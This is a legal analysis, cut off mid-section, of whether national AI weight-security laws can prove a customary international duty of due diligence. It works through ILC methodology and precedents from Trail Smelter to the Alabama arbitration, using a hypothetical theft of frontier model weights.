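# Can national AI security laws prove a customary duty of due diligence?

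## The question and the legal terms it uses

Customary international law, or custom, is unwritten law that binds states, based on a general practice that they accept as law. Some jurisdictions now require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to protect the files that make up those models or to publish how they protect them. A lawyer could read these laws as evidence of a wider customary rule that every state, even one without such a law, must guard against leaks from the AI companies on its territory. The question is whether the evidence supports that reading.

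Suppose a company in state A trains a frontier model. Thieves break into its network, copy the model's weights and use the model to attack the software that runs state B's power grid, leaving parts of B without electricity for a week. A's government took no part in the theft, but it had no law on how the company should secure its weights, and A and B have no treaty on the subject. B claims compensation. Its lawyers argue that custom obliged A to exercise due diligence against leaks of this kind, and that A broke this duty by not making the company secure the weights. They cite several other countries' statutes as proof that the duty exists. A replies that it never agreed to any such duty and that other countries' statutes do not bind it.

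A is right that a foreign statute does not bind it. B therefore has to show that the statutes, taken together, are evidence of an unwritten rule that binds A along with everyone else.

### Weights, custom and due diligence

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. RAND, an American research institute, says they encode the model's core capabilities. Training a frontier model is slow and expensive, but its weights can be copied like any other files, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer's permission. Once a copy has been stolen, A can punish the company but can hardly get the weights back, so B's complaint concerns what A failed to do before the theft.

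B relies on custom because it has no treaty to use. A treaty binds the states that join it, whereas custom in principle binds all states. In July 2025, for example, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, delivered an advisory opinion on climate change. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ’s climate ruling* (2025), the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate are customary, so they apply even to states that never signed the climate treaties. However, a state can stay outside a customary rule if it objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming. Some rules, known as particular custom, also bind only a limited group of states that have each accepted them. A has not objected to anything in this case, so if B can prove a general rule, that rule will bind A even without A's consent.

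The court's Statute describes custom as "evidence of a general practice accepted as law", so proving a custom requires showing both a general practice and its acceptance as law. The practice required is state practice, meaning what states do and say through any of their organs. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), the fullest modern guide, counts the acts of legislatures and courts as well as those of diplomats and armies. A state's treatment of its own nationals can also count, so a law need not mention foreigners to be relevant. However, other states must know of the practice, and inaction counts only where the state deliberately chose not to act. The conduct of private companies does not count. If every AI developer in the world chose to secure its model weights, that would add nothing to state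 practice, though governments' reactions to it might.

The other half is opinio juris, or acceptance as law, which means that states follow the practice from a sense of legal right or obligation. The Commission's example of a practice without opinio juris is the red carpet for a visiting head of state, which governments roll out regularly though none of them thinks international law requires it. Acting out of courtesy, convenience, political advantage or a wish to comply with one's own domestic law is not enough. Two parliaments could pass identical statutes on securing model weights, one to keep a trade secret from a foreign rival and the other because its members believe international law obliges them to protect their neighbours. Only the second would supply evidence of opinio juris. States that witness the practice must also have understood it as being in accordance with custom.

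B alleges a duty of due diligence, which is a standard of conduct. A state must take reasonable measures to prevent a harm, but it does not guarantee the result. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice distinguished obligations of conduct from obligations of result. The Paris Agreement's requirement that each party submit a national climate plan every five years is an obligation of result, so a party that submits none is in breach. For an obligation of conduct, the court looks at whether the state made its best efforts, using all the means at its disposal. This standard varies with the circumstances, and the court held that the seriousness of climate change made it stringent for preparing those plans.

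The theft alone therefore does not prove that A breached its duty. A could have inspected the company every month and still lost the weights to a very good thief. B has to identify something that A should have done but didn't, and the obvious candidate is passing the missing statute. Customary law already contains a more general duty to prevent harm, which forbids a state to let activities under its jurisdiction injure other states. Lawyers also measure compliance with that duty by due diligence. B's claim is more specific and rests on a different kind of evidence.

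### The ILC Conclusions

The Statute's short phrase leaves a judge to work out, for example, how many states are enough and how anyone can know what a state believes. In 2018, the International Law Commission adopted 16 conclusions (the "ILC Conclusions") in an attempt to answer such questions in one place. Lawyers read them together with their commentaries.

The International Law Commission is a body of 34 legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 1947 to promote the codification and "progressive development" of international law. According to the Commission's summary of the project, it took up custom in 2012 and appointed one of its members, the British lawyer Sir Michael Wood, as Special Rapporteur, the person who researches a topic and proposes the drafts. The project was first titled "Formation and evidence of customary international law". In 2013 the Commission changed "Formation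 and evidence" to "Identification", which fits the final text better because the ILC Conclusions are about establishing whether a rule exists and deal only in passing with how rules form. Wood wrote five reports. The Commission adopted a complete draft in 2016, asked governments to comment by the start of 2018, and adopted the final text in the summer of 2018.

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, responded with a resolution adopted without a vote, *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The resolution welcomed the International Law Commission's adoption of the conclusions, took note of them, and brought them to the attention of everyone who may have to identify rules of custom. This response was favorable but slightly cooler than the Commission had proposed, since it had recommended that the Assembly "commend" the conclusions to states. Nothing in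 the resolution turns them into law. The Commission's guide to its work, updated in March 2026, lists the conclusions and the resolution as the final outcome, with no treaty after them.

So the ILC Conclusions bind nobody. Wood himself is firm about this in *The UN International Law Commission and Customary International Law* (2020). He points out that the Commission "is not a legislature" and that its parent body, the General Assembly, is not one either, because the states that negotiated the UN Charter in 1945 rejected every proposal to let the Assembly make binding law. Wood classes the Commission's output as a "subsidiary means", an aid to finding the law that is not itself a source of law.

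It is nevertheless an unusually strong aid. States comment on the Commission's drafts at every stage, which they do not do for a professor's textbook, and the International Court of Justice regularly draws on the results. Some members wanted to recognise the Commission's standing explicitly, while others, as Wood recalls, thought it wrong for the Commission to "blow its own trumpet". They settled on a paragraph in the commentary under which the weight of the Commission's findings depends above all on how states receive them. The ILC Conclusions do well by that test, because the General Assembly welcomed them without a vote. They also draw heavily on the International Court's judgments, so A or B would be arguing against those judgments too if it wanted a court to use another method.

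The ILC Conclusions cover only how to identify rules of customary international law, not whether a particular rule, such as a duty to secure AI models, exists. They also generally leave open who bears the burden of proof. But under the Conclusions, if nobody can establish a general practice accepted as law, the alleged rule does not exist.

### Why there are two inquiries

Conclusion 2, the core of the method, requires both a general practice and its acceptance as law. A practice not accepted as law is mere usage, however widespread. The International Law Commission describes a belief that something is or ought to be the law as "mere aspiration" if no practice supports it.

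Some scholars have challenged the two-element approach by arguing that widespread and consistent practice is usually enough on its own. Others, many of them human rights lawyers, would rely mainly on what states profess and require less practice. Wood reports that the approach survived both challenges, with support from states and case law. The dispute matters to B's claim because B's evidence consists of statutes, and if practice alone were enough, B would have to prove only one of the two elements.

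Conclusion 3 adds that each element needs its own assessment of evidence, and that the existence of one is not enough to prove the other. If regular conduct were enough to prove a belief in legal duty, the second element would never exclude anything, and every habit of governments, including the red carpet, would become law.

The *Asylum* case of 1950, between Colombia and Peru, illustrates both inquiries. Colombia had sheltered a Peruvian politician in its embassy and claimed that a regional custom let it alone make the final decision that his offence was political. The International Court of Justice rejected the alleged custom on both grounds. It found that state practice was too fluctuating and contradictory to establish a constant usage. It also found that when states had respected asylum, they seemed to have done so for convenience or political expediency, rather than from any feeling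 of legal obligation.

The same document can still be evidence of both practice and opinio juris. The International Law Commission gives the example of a national court's judgment, which is an act of the state and may also contain the court's view that custom requires the outcome. A statute can work the same way. Its text, and how officials apply it, are evidence of practice. If the minister who introduced the bill told parliament that international law required it, that statement is evidence of opinio juris. B's lawyers may therefore use the same statute for both elements, provided that they establish each one separately.

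### The argument under test

A weight-security law, in what follows, is any national, sub-national or EU rule that requires a developer to protect model weights or to disclose how it does so. B's argument then runs like this:

1. Weight-security laws are state practice.
2. The practice is general and consistent.
3. States accept the practice as law.
4. The content of the practice matches the duty that B alleges.

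Therefore, custom obliges every state to exercise due diligence against the leakage of model weights from private companies.

The argument needs all four premises. The first three follow the ILC Conclusions closely, with "general" meaning sufficiently widespread and representative. The fourth is easier to overlook. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, on the division of the seabed, the International Court of Justice asked whether a treaty provision had become custom, and it required virtually uniform practice "in the sense of the provision invoked". Practice supports the rule that states actually follow, which may not be the rule a claimant wants. B alleges a duty that one state owes to other states, but a weight-security law places a duty on a company, so B has to explain how evidence of the company's duty is also evidence of the state's duty.

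Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for an international duty concerning AI on different grounds. They contend that states are already obliged to regulate AI because it could cause human extinction. They base this on the right to life in human rights law and on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. They cite national AI rules mainly as examples of how little governments have done about the risk of extinction. Unlike B's argument, theirs doesn't depend on any country having passed a weight-security law.

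"The duty that the statutes are said to prove" defines the alleged duty, because premise 4 cannot be tested until the duty has a definite content. "Earlier cases in which national statutes were used to prove custom" examines the whole step from statutes to custom, especially premises 1 and 3. "What AI laws require about model weights, and whose practice they are" tests premise 1 and sets out the requirements to be compared with the duty under premise 4. For premise 2, "Whether so few states can amount to a general practice" covers the number and spread of states, and "What revoked, amended and vetoed rules do to the evidence" covers consistency. "Whether legislators acted from a sense of duty to other states" tests premise 3. "What the statutes can show without proving custom" considers how B could still use the statutes if a premise fails, and "What the evidence supports" gives the overall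 answer.

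## The duty that the statutes are said to prove

B says that A owed it due diligence against leaks of model weights. Lawyers can mean two different things by this, and A has one answer to both. The three claims are easy to run together, so each needs a name:

- (a) The new-rule claim: custom now contains a specific rule that every state must make frontier developers on its territory take reasonable measures to secure their weights.
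- (b) The existing-duty claim: the older duty to prevent harm already covers leaked weights, and national laws only help a court decide how much diligence to expect.
- (c) The no-duty claim: no binding duty under custom reaches model weights yet.

B's four-premise argument supports the new-rule claim, so B needs both a general practice and opinio juris specifically on securing weights. B's case for these rests almost entirely on the weight-security laws. B also has to explain why any state that hosts a frontier developer but has chosen not to pass such a law doesn't undermine the claim.

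The existing-duty claim depends much less on how many states have passed such laws. B has to show that customary law already includes a duty broad enough to cover harm done with stolen software, that A could foresee a serious risk, and that A did less than it reasonably could. If B can show the first two, even two or three foreign statutes may help it show the third, because they are evidence of what a government can do. But A can point to measures other than a statute, such as lending the company its own security experts.

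A's claim that it owes no duty needs the least proof, because B's claim under custom fails unless B proves a new rule or a relevant existing one. A's position is stronger still because several governments have said publicly that diligence in this field is voluntary.

People tend to mix up the claims when they have too little evidence for one of them. An advocate who finds only a handful of weight-security laws may cite famous judgments about air and water pollution to make up for the shortage. Those judgments are good evidence of a duty to prevent harm, but they don't show that any more states require developers to secure weights.

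### How courts built the existing duty

The idea that a state owes other states diligence goes back at least to the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872. Ridings (2025), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, explains that lawyers first saw this duty as a consequence of sovereignty, because a state that controls its territory must protect the rights of other states there. Penelope Ridings is the Special Rapporteur on due diligence for the International Law Commission, which took up the topic in 2025.

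*Trail Smelter* applied the idea to smoke. Fumes from a smelter in Canada were drifting into the United States, and the two countries agreed by treaty in 1935 to arbitrate the dispute. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The International Court of Justice regards this award as the first recognition of the duty as a principle of international law. The word "permit" helps B because it covers a government that merely lets a company carry on. The tribunal's formula makes no allowance for a state's wealth or ability.

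In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered Albania's failure to warn British warships of mines in its waters, which damaged the ships and killed 44 sailors. The court based Albania's duty to warn on "general and well-recognized principles", including the principle that no state may knowingly let its territory "be used for acts contrary to the rights of other States". This principle covers any right of another state, whether or not the environment is involved, but it applies only to a state that knows of the acts. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, points out that the court would not presume knowledge merely because the source of the harm was on Albanian territory. UNIDIR also finds a second condition in the judgment, that reasonable action by the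 state must have had a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm, so a state's capability limits what it owes.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills on the river it shares with Uruguay. A 1975 treaty governed the river, but the court also described prevention as a customary rule that originates in the diligence a state owes in its own territory. A state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The court later read that phrase to mean more capable states must do more.

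Under *Pulp Mills*, diligence also requires a state to adopt appropriate rules, show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement" and exercise administrative control. If A had passed a weight-security law and then ignored it, the law would not have been much of a defence. But the court left a good deal to each state. It required an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that might do significant harm across a border, but let each state decide in its own legislation what the assessment must contain.

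The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) has worked from a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Its 2011 advisory opinion dealt with deep-seabed mining by state-sponsored companies. This is closer to B's problem than a river dispute is, because the danger comes from a private industry under state supervision. The tribunal held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even before the science is certain. It expected stricter diligence for riskier activities. It also applied the same basic duties to rich and poor sponsoring states, partly to stop companies from seeking out lenient sponsors.

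In 2024 the tribunal applied the convention to greenhouse gases. According to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*, the tribunal called the standard of diligence "stringent" because of the risk of serious and irreversible harm to the sea. It assessed risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, so an unlikely harm can still require great care if it would be severe enough. States with greater capabilities and resources must do more, but all states need a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, and must be vigilant in making it work.

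The International Court of Justice applied much of this reasoning to the customary duty in its climate opinion of July 2025. It held that the duty covers harm to the climate, which all states affect together, and rejected some governments' argument that it covered only direct cross-border harm of the *Trail Smelter* kind. The more probable and serious the harm, the court held, the more a state must do. It also expected states to use readily available technology, with allowance for cost, and said that a state without the resources to obtain or act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. The court considered the standard for the climate stringent, partly because the risk is "indisputably established".

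The passage most useful to B concerns private companies. Ridings notes that a state may be responsible if it fails to pass the laws needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. B accuses A of the same kind of omission. But Ridings also notes that neither court explained what a "stringent" standard requires beyond an ordinary one, so B would gain little from the word alone.

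Besson's *Due diligence in international law* (2023) lists the main factors that make the standard vary, including knowledge of the risk, control over its source, capacity to act, the degree of risk and the severity of the harm. Applied to A, these factors give a mixed result. A could regulate the company, and the harm was severe, but A had no control over the thieves and may not have known that the company's network was weak.

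The cases offer B two duties, but neither quite fits its claim. The duty in *Corfu Channel* protects all the rights of other states, but depends on what a state knows. The duty in *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion requires a state to legislate and supervise companies before anything has gone wrong, but it protects the environment. B complains of a lack of precautions, and its injury was to an electricity supply. It therefore needs a single rule that combines the broad protection of *Corfu Channel* with the advance precautions of *Pulp Mills*. None of these courts had to decide whether such a rule exists.

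### From smoke and mines to copied files

Copied weights differ from smoke in ways that may matter legally. Nothing physical crosses the border. The company still has its files, and B is unharmed until somebody decides to use the model against its grid, possibly from a third country. In that case, A's territory is only the place the weights were stolen from, and A is also a victim of the crime.

B would have a stronger case if it focused on the blackout rather than the copying of files, because a week without electricity can cause physical harm by killing people and damaging equipment. It is uncertain whether that is enough. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities that risk causing it "through their physical consequences". A chemical plant that leaks into a river fits that description. The blackout is harder to describe as a physical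 consequence of training an AI model, since it happened only because criminals stole the model and then chose a target.

If the thieves had used the model to read B's diplomatic mail, B's case would be weaker because there would be no physical damage. States have not agreed to treat data like physical things even in the law of war. UNIDIR finds them divided over whether digital data is an "object". That dispute concerns attacks in armed conflict, so it does not settle B's claim, but it makes an unstated consensus on data in peacetime less likely.

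A more basic objection is that nobody can extend a customary rule by interpreting it. Pomson (2023), in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities*, argues that one must go back to the practice that states accepted as law. An older precedent counts for a cyber activity only if no significant features distinguish the two. A government's statement counts as opinio juris only if the government meant to accept a rule that applies to the activity. *Trail Smelter* would probably not help B on this test, because the smelter's fumes did their damage without anyone else's decision, whereas B's injury depended on two separate crimes.

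B has a reasonable answer to Pomson's strict test. The commentary to the ILC Conclusions allows some deduction, with caution, where a possible rule operates against the background of a more general rule that itself rests on practice and opinio juris. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 2025 when it held that the existing duty to protect the environment also covered the climate, without looking for a separate practice of preventing climate change. B can argue that it is also applying an existing rule to new facts.

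The court could say that the climate is part of the environment, but an electricity company's software is not, so B has to start from a more general rule against harming other states. It is unclear whether custom contains a rule this general that requires states to take precautions in advance. In the abstract of a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings leaves open whether the climate opinion allowed for a general duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states or limited diligence to a standard attached to particular duties.

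Her colleagues on the Commission are wary of generalising too fast. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, warns that most of the detailed practice comes from environmental and climate law, and that some of it may be too closely tied to that field to apply elsewhere. He recalls that an earlier study group at the International Law Association ended because it lacked a method that worked across fields. But he also reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a duty of diligence that extends beyond environmental harm, so B's extension has some support from governments.

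### The dispute over cyber operations

Governments have argued for years about the closest parallel to B's problem, hacking that comes from or passes through a state's territory. In a 2000 resolution, the UN General Assembly urged states to ensure their laws left no safe havens for people who criminally misuse information technology. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, includes the resolution in the background to the duty. The Assembly asked for legislation against criminals, but its resolution doesn't cover how the companies they rob should secure themselves.

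In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a more specific norm, which asks a state not to let anyone use its territory, with its knowledge, to commit internationally wrongful acts through information and communications technology. The norm is voluntary and non-binding. In 2021 another such group explained that, under this norm, a state should take reasonable and feasible steps to stop wrongful activity on its territory if it is aware of the activity or has been notified of it in good faith. The group did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks.

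States disagree about whether a binding duty exists alongside the norm. Thirteen states, eleven of them European, have said that due diligence in cyberspace is an obligation under international law: Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. CCDCOE, whose own analysis assumes that the duty is binding, reports that Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada have described it as voluntary. EU Cyber Direct's report *Due Diligence* finds that European and Chinese views of the duty's status also differ. This matters more here than for most rules because several leading AI developers are based in China.

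The disagreement is about both the norm and the law behind it. UNIDIR (2023) traces the norm to the due diligence principle in international law, but notes that states are still divided over whether it is an expectation of voluntary behaviour or an obligation with legal consequences. The answer matters to B, which wants compensation, because a state does not owe damages merely for failing to follow a voluntary norm.

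The UN's latest general text on the subject did not resolve this. It came from a working group open to all member states, which finished in July 2025. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* quotes the group's mandate to study how international law applies to states' use of these technologies and to promote common understandings. Digital Watch, a website that follows digital policy, reported that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others complained during the last round of negotiations that the draft did not properly reflect their discussions of due diligence. Canada wanted the text to cover due diligence even though it regards the norm as voluntary, so a government's wish to discuss the duty doesn't prove that it considers the duty binding.

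A permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism, has since replaced the working group. At its first substantive session, in July 2026, the European Union listed due diligence among the fundamental principles and rules of international law that apply to cyberspace. It added that more than 100 states had now published positions on how international law applies there, alone or jointly, including through a common position of the African Union. The African Union's position partly answers Pomson, who wrote in 2023 that he knew of no African state with a detailed position. But a state can publish a position without accepting a duty of due diligence, so the figure does not show how many states accept one. In a statement read out by Switzerland, a cross-regional group of 33 states called clarifying how international law applies central to the forum's work, which suggests that the duty is not yet settled.

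Even if the duty is binding, as some states say, that would not be enough for B. The norm concerns a government that knows of wrongful activity on its territory and lets it continue, whereas B complains that A did nothing beforehand to make a company harder to rob. The norm would fit the facts much better if A had learned of the break-in while the thieves were still copying files and had ignored a request for help. Otherwise, B has to argue that A should have known about the risk. Oyarzábal would like the Commission to examine that standard more closely, since a state with greater technical ability may be expected to know more. ELAC's *Cyber Due Diligence in International Law* (2022), an Oxford report, treats knowledge, the type of harm and the threshold of harm as separate questions, and B could lose on any of them.

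The International Law Commission may eventually settle some of this. Ridings submitted her first report in 2026, but in May of that year the Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, still listed the outcome as "work in progress". Ridings says on her website, on a page titled *International Law Commission*, that states have been asked for examples of their practice, which will feed into her second report. For now, A and B can cite a finished Commission text on the identification of custom, but not on diligence in general.

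### Whether diligence needs another rule to attach to

Scholars disagree about what the same evidence shows. Kenny (2023), of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, finds too little state practice and opinio juris for a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace. He thinks the scholars who assert one are describing the law as they would like it to be.

Kenny's argument starts from the practice of the International Court of Justice, which first finds a rule that binds the state and only then asks whether that rule requires diligence. In *Corfu Channel*, as Kenny reads it, the rule was the right of ships to pass through coastal waters. In *Pulp Mills* it was the river treaty and the custom on environmental harm. When the court held in 2007 that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide at Srebrenica, it said it was not laying down a general approach for every treaty or rule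 that obliges states to prevent something. McDonald (2019), then a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, had already argued that one can tell whether diligence is required only by looking at the rule in question.

Kenny then looks for a rule about cyber operations and finds that states reached consensus in the UN on a voluntary norm. He reasons that states would hardly have agreed to call the norm voluntary if they believed they were already obliged to follow it.

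Coco and de Souza Dias take a different view of what B would have to find. In *'Cyber Due Diligence'* they describe a patchwork of existing duties, each of which requires some diligence in its own area. They object to an "all-or-nothing" debate in which either states have agreed to a special rule for cyberspace or they owe no diligence there at all. In *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias 2024), a chapter for a handbook on warfare, they extend this view to AI. They argue that international obligations apply to new technologies unless states have limited them to old ones. The patchwork includes the *Corfu Channel* duty, the duty to prevent significant harm, human rights law and the law of war. They think states may have to carry out impact assessments, test systems, keep humans involved and regulate.

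Kenny agrees that a state must be diligent wherever a binding rule requires it, and Coco and Dias agree that diligence is a standard found inside other duties. They disagree mainly about one sentence of *Corfu Channel*. Kenny reads that sentence as being about the passage of ships, while Coco and Dias read it as a general rule that also covers acts by private persons and what a state should have known.

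The wording of the judgment favours Coco and Dias's view that the duty is general. The court listed the duty not to let one's territory be used against other states separately from the freedom of maritime communication, which would have been odd if the duty were only about ships. Governments have also treated the duty as general. Ridings describes their recent statements on cyberspace as a revival of the *Corfu Channel* duty in its original form, as an obligation in its own right. The extension of the duty to what a state should have known is less well supported, because the court spoke of a state that acts "knowingly".

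Kenny's evidence about the UN norm weakens B's claim of a new rule more than B's claim of an existing duty. The norm does not refute the existing duty, because states cannot abolish a binding duty by repeating part of it in a voluntary text. But it is poor evidence for a new rule. If states would not commit themselves to stopping attacks they know about, it is hard to believe they have quietly accepted a more demanding obligation to make companies secure their files in advance.

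Coco and Dias also do not supply the step that B needs, from the harmful use of an AI system to the earlier theft that made the use possible. Their example of a wrong under the *Corfu Channel* duty is the use of social media algorithms to spread disinformation about elections and medical treatments. In that example, the harmful use is itself the activity that a state has to stop.

*Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) takes the minority view that diligence belongs among the rules that decide when a state is responsible for a breach, rather than among those that set out what the state must do. The Commission considered something similar while drafting its articles on state responsibility, but left it out. B would be unwise to build its case on this theory, because it would have to win a dispute about the structure of international law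 before reaching the facts.

### A duty to regulate AI as such

Druzin and colleagues start from the risk of human extinction, so their case doesn't depend on the argument about hacking. They argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk to humanity. They then use the right to life to turn the principle into a positive obligation on states.

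The courts have used precaution more narrowly than this. In 2011, ITLOS treated it as an integral part of due diligence. In 2025, the International Court of Justice held that precaution, where it applies, guides states in working out what their customary duty requires. Under both opinions, a state that already has a duty cannot use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for waiting, but neither court used precaution to create a new duty. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal contours.

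The duty therefore has to come from the right to life. That right is a better foundation than precaution alone, because human rights treaties bind most states and can require them to protect people against private actors as well as officials. But a state owes these duties mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, and the people who lost their electricity live in B. Oyarzábal notes that human rights bodies increasingly hold that states must regulate businesses to prevent violations abroad, but he says it is unresolved what kind of duty this is. An inhabitant of A who feared an AI disaster could rely on the right to life more easily than B's government could.

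The evidence of risk is also weaker for AI than it was for the climate. The climate opinion rested on settled science, whereas Druzin and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity. They rely partly on a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could lead to a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A court might well accept the survey as a plausible indication of risk, which was enough for ITLOS. But this would help B only if B had already shown that A owed it a duty.

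Even if the whole argument succeeds, A's duty is only to reduce the risk of extinction. Protecting weights is one way to do that, since neither the developer nor A's government can control a stolen model. But A could reply that it chose another way, such as limits on training the most dangerous models, and B's week without electricity would not show that this choice was unreasonable.

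## Earlier cases in which national statutes were used to prove custom

To prove a new rule, B has to use other countries' statutes to establish an obligation on A, which has no such statute. Four earlier tribunals faced some version of this problem, in disputes over ships' lights, Confederate warships, lawsuits against Germany and a bombing in Beirut. Lawyers relied on national laws in all four cases, but only two tribunals used those laws to find a new rule, and one of those two decisions was heavily criticized.

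### Ships' lights: *The Scotia*

The clearest successful use of statutes to prove custom was in *The Scotia*, a U.S. Supreme Court case from the December 1871 term. One night in April 1867, the British steamer *Scotia* met the American sailing ship *Berkshire* in the middle of the Atlantic. British and American rules required steamers and sailing ships to carry coloured side lights, but only steamers could carry a white light, which went at the masthead. The *Berkshire* had no coloured lights, just a white one about four feet above its deck. An officer on the *Scotia* mistook this for the masthead light of a steamer near the horizon. The ships collided, the *Berkshire* sank with its cargo, and its owners sued.

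Their lawyer, J. C. Carter, admitted that the *Berkshire* had broken an act of Congress, but argued that a British ship could not rely on an American domestic regulation on the high seas. He said national statutes had no force there separately, so they could have none in combination. He asked, "How many nations must join?" and who would tell the "unlettered mariner" that the world's statutes were finally in harmony. A could ask much the same question about AI companies.

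Justice Strong, writing for the court, agreed that "no statute of one or two nations can create obligations for the world". But he listed 33 states, "almost every commercial nation in existence", that had adopted the same rules on lights by the end of 1864, and concluded that general acceptance had made those rules the law of the sea. He did not say how many states would have been enough. He answered Carter that maritime law had always grown this way. The sea code of ancient Rhodes, for example, at first applied only to Rhodians and spread because other maritime nations accepted it.

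This precedent is weaker for B than it looks, because the 33 states did not each get onto the list by passing a statute of their own. Britain issued the rules in January 1863, under an act that let any foreign government agree to have them apply to its ships outside British waters. When a government agreed, Britain extended the rules to that government's ships by an order in council, a formal order of the Crown. The United States passed a nearly identical act in 1864, which Britain also treated as agreement. Most of the other governments had only told Britain that they were willing to have the rules apply.

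That makes the evidence much stronger than separate statutes would be. A government that tells another government it will accept a rule for its ships on the high seas is making a commitment to another state, while a parliament that passes a statute may have no other state in mind. Carter himself noticed that Britain seemed to regard each foreign acceptance as completing a kind of convention, though he denied that the United States had joined one.

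The rule also concerned ships' lights, which work as signals only if everyone uses the same code. A British captain gained little from British rules if the ship ahead followed different ones, so every seafaring state had reason to want a common rule. Securing model weights is different, because a state can protect the files on its own territory whether or not its neighbours protect theirs.

The court held only that the rules were law "so far as relates to these vessels", and both ships came from states that had adopted them. It did not have to decide whether the rules bound a ship from a state that had never adopted them, which is A's position. The court also thought that the *Scotia* was blameless under the older maritime law alone, so the owners would probably have lost anyway. A court following the ILC Conclusions would look for practice and opinio juris separately, but Strong did not.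 His phrase "accepted as obligatory" comes close to opinio juris, but he inferred the acceptance from states' adoption of the rules.

### Neutral shipyards: the *Alabama* arbitration

The facts of the *Alabama* arbitration are closer to B's case. During the American Civil War, shipbuilders in Liverpool built a vessel that became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama*. Two other ships sent from Britain helped equip and arm it near Terceira, in the Azores, and it then captured and destroyed about seventy American vessels. The United States argued that Britain, as a neutral, should have stopped the *Alabama* from leaving. As in B's case, a private business in one country made something that other people used against another country. However, the shipbuilders supplied a customer, whereas A's company was the victim of a theft.

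The two governments agreed on the rules before the arbitration began. The 1871 *Treaty between the United States and Great Britain* (the Treaty of Washington) required a neutral to use due diligence to stop people fitting out a warship on its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe that the ship would attack a friendly power, and to use the same diligence to stop such a ship from leaving. But Britain put on record that it could not accept these rules as "principles of International Law which were in force" when the claims arose. It agreed only that the arbitrators should assume it had undertaken to follow them.

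This denial limits what the case can prove about custom, because the arbitrators could base Britain's duty on the treaty. The lawyers still argued at length about what national statutes show, and their arguments are much like those A and B would make.

The American side began with Britain's own Foreign Enlistment Act of 1819, which made it a crime to equip a ship for a foreign war without a royal licence. The U.S. State Department's *The duties which Great Britain, as a Neutral, should have observed* argued that domestic law is evidence of a "nation's estimate of its international duties" but does not limit those duties. It used the act to list what a neutral should prevent, from recruiting soldiers to adding guns to a visiting warship. This argument relied on Britain's own statute, so B cannot use it against A, which has passed no statute that could show how it sees its duties.

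The same document describes a statute whose purpose was much easier to establish. Parliament clearly had its duty to another state in mind when it passed an act on the privileges of ambassadors in Queen Anne's reign, after Peter the Great's ambassador was arrested for debt in London. Britain sent the Tsar an illuminated copy of the act as an apology. Lord Mansfield, an eighteenth-century judge, later explained that the act only declared existing law, apart from a new summary procedure for punishing offenders.

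The purpose of the 1819 act was less clear. *Sir Alexander Cockburn's dissenting opinion in the Alabama Claims Arbitration* (1872) cites its preamble's warning that equipping ships for foreign wars might "endanger the peace and welfare of this kingdom". Cockburn, Britain's arbitrator, wrote that a government that makes its law stricter than international law requires does so "not for the benefit of foreign states, but for its own protection". Other states therefore gain no right from the stricter law.

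Britain's lawyers cited a similar American example in a reply that The London Gazette printed in October 1872. They quoted advice that the US Attorney General, Hugh Legaré, gave in 1841. Legaré said that a neutral could lawfully supply warships to both sides in a war or to neither, and that the United States had chosen to forbid the trade. On his account, the American ban was a policy that international law permitted but did not require. Anyone who read only the text of the ban could easily have mistaken it for evidence of a duty.

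Even a reference to international law can be ambiguous. A royal commission had recommended a stricter British act, and Parliament largely followed its advice in 1870. The commissioners wrote that their changes would bring British law into "full conformity" with Britain's international obligations. The American lawyers took this to mean that international law already forbade everything the commissioners wanted to ban. Cockburn replied that the commissioners had also said they did not feel bound to consider whether their proposals went further than international law required. He was right that the report could not show which proposals were obligatory, since a statute can fulfill an international duty and also go well beyond it.

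Other countries' statutes, the kind of evidence B has, came up later in the arbitration. The U.S. State Department's *Miscellaneous considerations* surveyed the laws of twelve other countries: Belgium, Brazil, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Prussia, Russia, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It claimed that the survey showed the "general conscience of the world", but conceded that such laws do not determine a neutral's duties towards other governments. It mainly argued that other governments had used executive power to stop suspicious ships instead of waiting for a prosecution, so Britain could have done the same.

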